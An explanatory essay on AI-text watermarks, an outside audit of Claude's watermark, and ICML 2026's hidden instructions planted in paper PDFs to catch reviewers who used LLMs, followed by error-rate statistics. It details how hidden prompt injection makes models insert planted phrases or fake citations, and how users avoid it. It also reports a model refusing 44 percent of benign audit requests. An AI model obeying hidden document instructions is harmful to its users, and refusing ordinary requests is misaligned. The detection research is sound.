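In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) propose a watermark that many companies could use with a single shared key, so that a teacher would need only one test. Existing schemes would need more than a shared key, because they depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Of the six tokenisers that Wang and Li compare, Qwen2.5's treats "watermark" as one token, GPT-Neo's splits it into "water" and "mark", and TinyLlama's splits it into "wat", "erm" and "ark". A detector that splits the text differently from the model that wrote it reconstructs the wrong random numbers and loses most of the signal.

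ByteMark uses the key and the preceding few bytes to give every possible next byte a random score between 0 and 1. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, and in ordinary English each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte. While writing, each model averages these scores over the bytes of every candidate token and adds δ to the logits of the tokens with the highest averages. The models can keep their different vocabularies because the detector works from the finished text and doesn't need the token boundaries.

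The detector scores each distinct combination of preceding bytes and next byte once. Let m be the number of combinations and ū their average score. In text written without the key, each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so ū has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(12m). The z-score is

z = √(12m) × (ū − 1/2)

An essay with 1,200 distinct combinations and an average score of 0.52 has a z of 120 × 0.02 = 2.4 and a watermark p-value of about 0.008. There is no need to multiply this p-value by the number of companies.

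In Wang and Li's experiments, the mark also remained detectable when another participating model continued or rewrote the text, because that model added the same kind of mark. A student therefore could not hide forbidden writing just by passing it from one participating chatbot to another. But a student who proofreads with two permitted chatbots could end up with a stronger mark than a classmate who used one, so the calibration essays should include some proofread with both.

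If the companies shared a key, the differences in strength between models would remain, so the choice of calibration essays would matter as much as before. The detector would also no longer show which company's model the student had used.

A bad shared key would also affect every company, because they would all use the same fixed scores. If the context is only a few bytes long, common sequences such as "tion" and "the " could make a key unreliable, just as common word pairs did in the 1,000-key audit. Wang and Li set their experimental thresholds from human text, which corrects for this reliably only when the tested writing is similar to that text.

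### Checking a company's mark from outside

Teachers have to trust that a model watermarks its text as the company states. In an audit published in November 2026, Desyatirikov tried to check Claude's watermark without the key or the detector. He used a published test that asks a model to copy the start of a sentence and finish it with one of four words, such as the names of fruits. A string of digits comes just before the choice. If the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the digits should shift the model's preference in the same direction across many sentences.

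The test did not detect a watermark on Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten initial set-ups, although Anthropic states that the model is marked. The test failed in the same way on an open model using the version of SynthID-Text that counts the prompt as previous text. The watermark on the open model was active, but the test had the model copy digits from the prompt and measured those digits, the one place where the software left the text unmarked.

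Desyatirikov then gave Claude a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without the spaces, so that the model had to produce a new sequence. Only the last digit varied. Changing it moved the average share of Fable's favourite word by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. Desyatirikov's pre-set plan did not allow this, so the official result was inconclusive.

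Better evidence came when Anthropic began listing the two comparison models as marked. On the same prompts, with no refusals, Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 points to 47, and its preferences now closely matched Fable's (a correlation of 0.86). Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 showed similar patterns. Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. The size of a shift is weak evidence by itself, since an unmarked open model, Qwen3-8B, produced one of 59 points, but the change in Sonnet 5 is much harder to explain without a watermark.

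If these Claude models share keys, as their similar patterns suggest, a teacher correcting for multiple tests can count Anthropic as one key instead of counting every model. The audit provides evidence that a watermark exists, but it doesn't help set the threshold because it doesn't measure how often Anthropic's detector flags human writing or proofread essays. Only people with access to the detector can measure that.

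### What a detected mark is evidence of

According to Anthropic, a watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. How this affects an accusation depends on what the student says happened. For example, a teacher might initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the model wrote a 400-token psychology essay, then check it with a detector that finds the mark in 95 percent of fully generated essays.

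If the only alternative is that the student used no AI, and the detector wrongly finds a mark in 1 percent of such essays, a positive result raises the probability that the model wrote the essay from 20 to 96 percent. If the alternative is that the model heavily edited the student's own draft, and the detector finds a mark in 80 percent of such essays, the same result raises the probability only to 23 percent. The mark is therefore strong evidence against a student who denies using the chatbot, but adds little if the student admits using it for editing.

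People can also weaken a mark by rewording the text, and can sometimes learn to imitate one.

A more basic objection, which also applies to limits on the machine-written share, is that a watermark records word choice and does not measure intellectual contribution. If a scholar develops a new argument in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the paper will be strongly marked even though every idea is the scholar's. A better detector would not change this result, because Claude did choose the words.

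This is a decisive objection to using a mark as proof that someone else did the thinking, but a mark could still have a more modest use. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's guide, suggests that a watermark could become part of the evidence in a dispute about authorship or the degree of AI involvement. It would be most useful where it contradicts a specific statement. If a student says they used no AI on an essay, a strong mark is a good reason to ask for drafts and notes. If the student says they used AI only to translate it, the teacher should expect the same mark, and only the original draft and a conversation about the argument can show whose work it is.

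## A conference that barred reviewers from using AI: testing thousands of texts at once

A teacher who relies on Anthropic's or Google's watermark needs the company's detector. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) didn't need one because they hid their own mark in the documents they sent out. The conference received 24,661 papers and had nearly 18,000 reviewers. Many of the reviewers had agreed not to use language models, and the organisers tested about 53,000 of their reviews.

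### Two rules for reviewers

The conference had two rules because its community was divided. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey of 74 past reviewers. About 40 percent strongly preferred a ban on LLMs, and about 30 percent strongly preferred being allowed to use them. The table summarises the rules ICML adopted.

| Use of a language model | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
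|---|---|---|
| Understanding the paper and related work | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Polishing a review that the reviewer has written | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Judging the paper, or outlining or writing the review | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The conservative policy excuses inadvertent use of AI through web search or a spelling and grammar checker. Authors could require it for their own papers, but the organisers did not impose it on any reviewer who had strongly preferred the permissive one.

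### Phrases hidden in the paper

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling language models to include both phrases in their review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review usually contained the phrases.

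The method follows *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hid instructions in white text at the end of real conference papers, then had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review the papers. The instructions asked for three kinds of text to be included in the reviews: a stock opening sentence with interchangeable parts, a rare technical term, and an invented citation such as "Baker et al. (2008)". The invented citation appeared in 98.6 percent of the reviews on average. The technical term was less reliable, appearing in 95 percent of reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 45 percent of those by OpenAI's o1-mini.

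The citation also survived at least 94 percent of the time when another model paraphrased the review, whereas the stock opening always disappeared. These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. In ICML's own trials shortly before its submission deadline, most of the newer models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

### Why the chance of a coincidence is known

The conference randomly draws the phrases for its hidden instruction, so it needs no calibration set and no key. With a green list, the model's owner makes the random choice and keeps the key. The null hypothesis is that the hidden instruction had no influence on the review. A reviewer who worked without a model could not know which phrases the conference had drawn, so the draw is independent of what they wrote.

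Suppose an honest review happens to contain v of the N phrases in the dictionary. The chance that both planted phrases are among them is

v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With N = 170,000 and v = 8, the chance of a false match in one review is about 1 in 500 million. If all 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight dictionary phrases each, the chance of at least one false match would be about 1 in 10,000, which is the figure the organisers report.

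A reviewer who often uses stock phrases has a higher v, but the organisers can count v in the review. Rao and colleagues' test for single reviews does not flag a review that contains more than a set number of dictionary phrases. The conference also avoids the problem of bad keys by drawing new phrases for each paper, so a reviewer's habits can't consistently match them.

All of this depends on the phrases being drawn at random. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge", and one reviewer found the same prompt in all four of her papers. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, the formula would not apply, and the organisers would have to estimate from older reviews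 how often people write such phrases unprompted.

### Flags and penalties at ICML

The test found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were barred from using AI. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it. The organisers then deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had matched.

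The heaviest penalty was the rejection of papers. Every ICML submission must have one author nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 reviewers had been nominated this way. The organisers rejected all 497 papers that these 398 represented, about 2 percent of submissions. Co-authors who had no part in the reviews lost their papers too, which is a strong reason to insist on a very low error rate.

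Hidden instructions can also cause false accusations that are not included in this error rate. At NeurIPS, the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden text after converting a paper to another format and at first rejected the paper, thinking its authors had planted the text to manipulate reviews. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. He also objects that such a trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

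### Most violations went undetected

The test flagged about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban. After the review process ended, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, leaving out those the test had caught. Of the 732 respondents who had been under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted using a language model.

These figures give an estimate of the test's power. About 11,000 reviewers were under the ban. If 22.5 percent of those not caught had used a model, about 2,400 violators went undetected, besides the 506 who were caught, and the test detected about one violator in six. The estimate is rough because only a small share of reviewers answered and some may not have admitted using a model.

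The low power is unsurprising, since Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless violations and the method was public for almost the whole review period. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem, or to improve a paragraph without giving it the paper, broke the rule, but their review would not have contained the phrases. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) adapts the idea to a teacher's take-home assignment and has the same gap. A student who retypes the question leaves out the hidden instruction, so a missing phrase does not show that the student wrote the answer.

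But the ban did change behaviour. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some willing reviewers to the two policies. Pangram, a commercial classifier, labelled 48.2 percent of the sampled reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35.4 percent under the permissive policy. Pangram's mistakes are unlikely to explain a difference between randomly assigned groups.

### A rule that permits polishing

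The same test matched about 2.9 percent of some 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. The organisers took no action, and they could not have acted on the matches fairly, because a review that followed the policy could also contain the phrases. In ICML's own example of compliant work, the reviewer gives the paper to a model, asks it questions, writes an assessment separately and then has the model polish the text. If the reviewer does the polishing in the same conversation, the hidden instruction is still in the model's context, and the model may add the phrases to the review.

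If the false positive rate means the share of compliant reviews flagged, it now depends on how reviewers use their chatbots and how readily each model follows the instruction, neither of which the random draw determines. The organisers would need a calibration set of polished reviews, and they would have only yes-or-no results to rank, because the test records only whether a review contains a match. The test would also miss a reviewer who asked a model for the paper's weaknesses and put them into their own words. In the survey, 14.8 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted asking a model to identify strengths or weaknesses.

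Classifiers do not solve the problem. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had models polish reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier. Pangram labelled 3.1 percent of the polished reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero, another commercial classifier, labelled 3.4 percent. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If 75,000 reviews complied with the policy, an error rate of 3 percent would produce 2,250 false accusations, and even a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 75.

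### Testing a whole class

A small error rate also adds up in a class of 100 students. If all of them followed the guideline, a test with an FPR of 0.05 would wrongly flag five on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 99.4 percent.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making at least one false accusation in the class, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. The teacher divides 0.05 by the number of essays, here 100, and flags only those with p-values of 0.0005 or less. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent. The same correction applies when testing one essay against several keys.

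The correction greatly increases the number of calibration essays needed for conformal p-values, because a p-value based on n calibration essays can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). To reach 0.0005, the teacher needs at least 1,999 calibration essays instead of 19.

Tests that use planted phrases have the same problem. Rao and colleagues tested their method on 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, to which they added 100 AI-generated reviews with planted text. They had 109,989 possible citations to plant, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/109,989, or about 0.000009. Even this was above the Bonferroni threshold for 10,122 reviews, about 0.000005, so the corrected test could not flag any review.

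They solved this by no longer giving every review an equal share of the permitted error. Most human-written reviews contain none of the possible citations, so they cannot produce a false match. If the reviews contain C possible citations in total, each has a 1/N chance of being the one planted for its review, so the chance of any false match is at most C/N. The human-written reviews contained about 320 possible citations and the AI-generated ones about 100 more, which gives a limit of roughly 420/109,989, or 0.4 percent. The test could therefore flag every match and still keep the family-wise error rate below 1 percent. It caught all 100 AI-generated reviews and flagged no others.

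If C is too large, the method discards common phrases, or reviews that contain many phrases, before checking which phrases were planted. With a limit of 0.1 percent, it dropped 22 citations and still caught 92 percent of the AI-generated reviews. It did much worse with rare technical terms. There were only 1,000 terms, and the average human-written review contained more than four. Even with a limit of 5 percent, the test caught only 4 of the 100 AI-generated reviews.

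### Allowing a small share of false flags

A teacher who mainly wants to decide which students to talk to may accept an occasional false flag if most flags are correct. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The teacher sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k essays.

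For example, with ten essays and α = 0.05, the limits for the four lowest p-values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. If those p-values are 0.002, 0.008, 0.014 and 0.03, and the others are all above 0.05, the third is the highest p-value within its limit, so the procedure flags three essays. An uncorrected test would flag four, and Bonferroni only one.

The procedure also needs fewer calibration essays when there are many violations. With 199 calibration essays, the lowest possible conformal p-value is 0.005. In a class of 100, the limit reaches 0.005 at the tenth essay. If ten students hand in essays with stronger watermarks than every calibration essay, the procedure flags all ten, but if only nine do, it flags nobody. Bonferroni could not flag anyone in either case.

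All the conformal p-values in a class depend on the same calibration essays, so an unlucky calibration set affects every student. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg limit still holds on average over calibration sets. Xie and colleagues test each essay separately and mention both corrections as possible extensions.

### How many flags are false

Without a correction, the share of false flags depends on how common violations are. If a share π of the texts break the rule, the expected numbers of flags give

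share of flags that are false ≈ (1 − π) × FPR / ((1 − π) × FPR + π × power)

In Xie and colleagues' simulation with Phi and the Gumbel-max watermark, the guideline allowed grammar correction, but some students also had awkward sentences rewritten. With 30 calibration essays, the test had a power of 41 percent and a false positive rate of 3.4 percent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 essays.

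| Violations among 1,000 essays | Violations flagged | Compliant essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 34 | 89% |
| 50 | 21 | 32 | 61% |
| 100 | 41 | 31 | 43% |
| 300 | 123 | 24 | 16% |

With 100 violations, the test still flags no more than 5 percent of compliant students, but about 43 percent of the students it flags have done nothing wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would prevent this, but with 30 calibration essays it would rarely flag anyone. The lowest possible p-value is 1/31, so the procedure would flag no one unless about 650 of the 1,000 essays had stronger marks than all 30 calibration essays.

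A much more powerful test can have the same problem. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) consider 20,000 papers and a detector with a power of 80 percent and an FPR of 1 percent. Like Xie and colleagues, they use the null hypothesis that the author worked in a way the policy permits. If 5 percent of the papers violate the policy, the detector flags 800 violations and 190 compliant papers. If only 1 percent do, it flags 160 violations and 198 compliant papers, so most of the flagged papers are compliant.

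At ICML, a test with a false positive rate of 1 percent could have flagged about 500 honest reviews. The conference's own test, which searched for planted phrases, flagged 795 reviews. It missed most violations, but the expected number of coincidental matches was close to zero. This made it a reasonable basis for rejecting papers, while a calibrated watermark test with 41 percent power would not be.

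Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend that a flag lead first to a request for clarification, and that a detector's report never be the sole basis for the most serious penalties. Suppose the teacher with 41 correct and 31 false flags asks each flagged student for drafts. If nine in ten compliant students can produce convincing drafts, but only one in five violators can, about 33 violators and 3 compliant students remain under suspicion. The share of innocent students among those under suspicion falls from 43 percent to about 8 percent.
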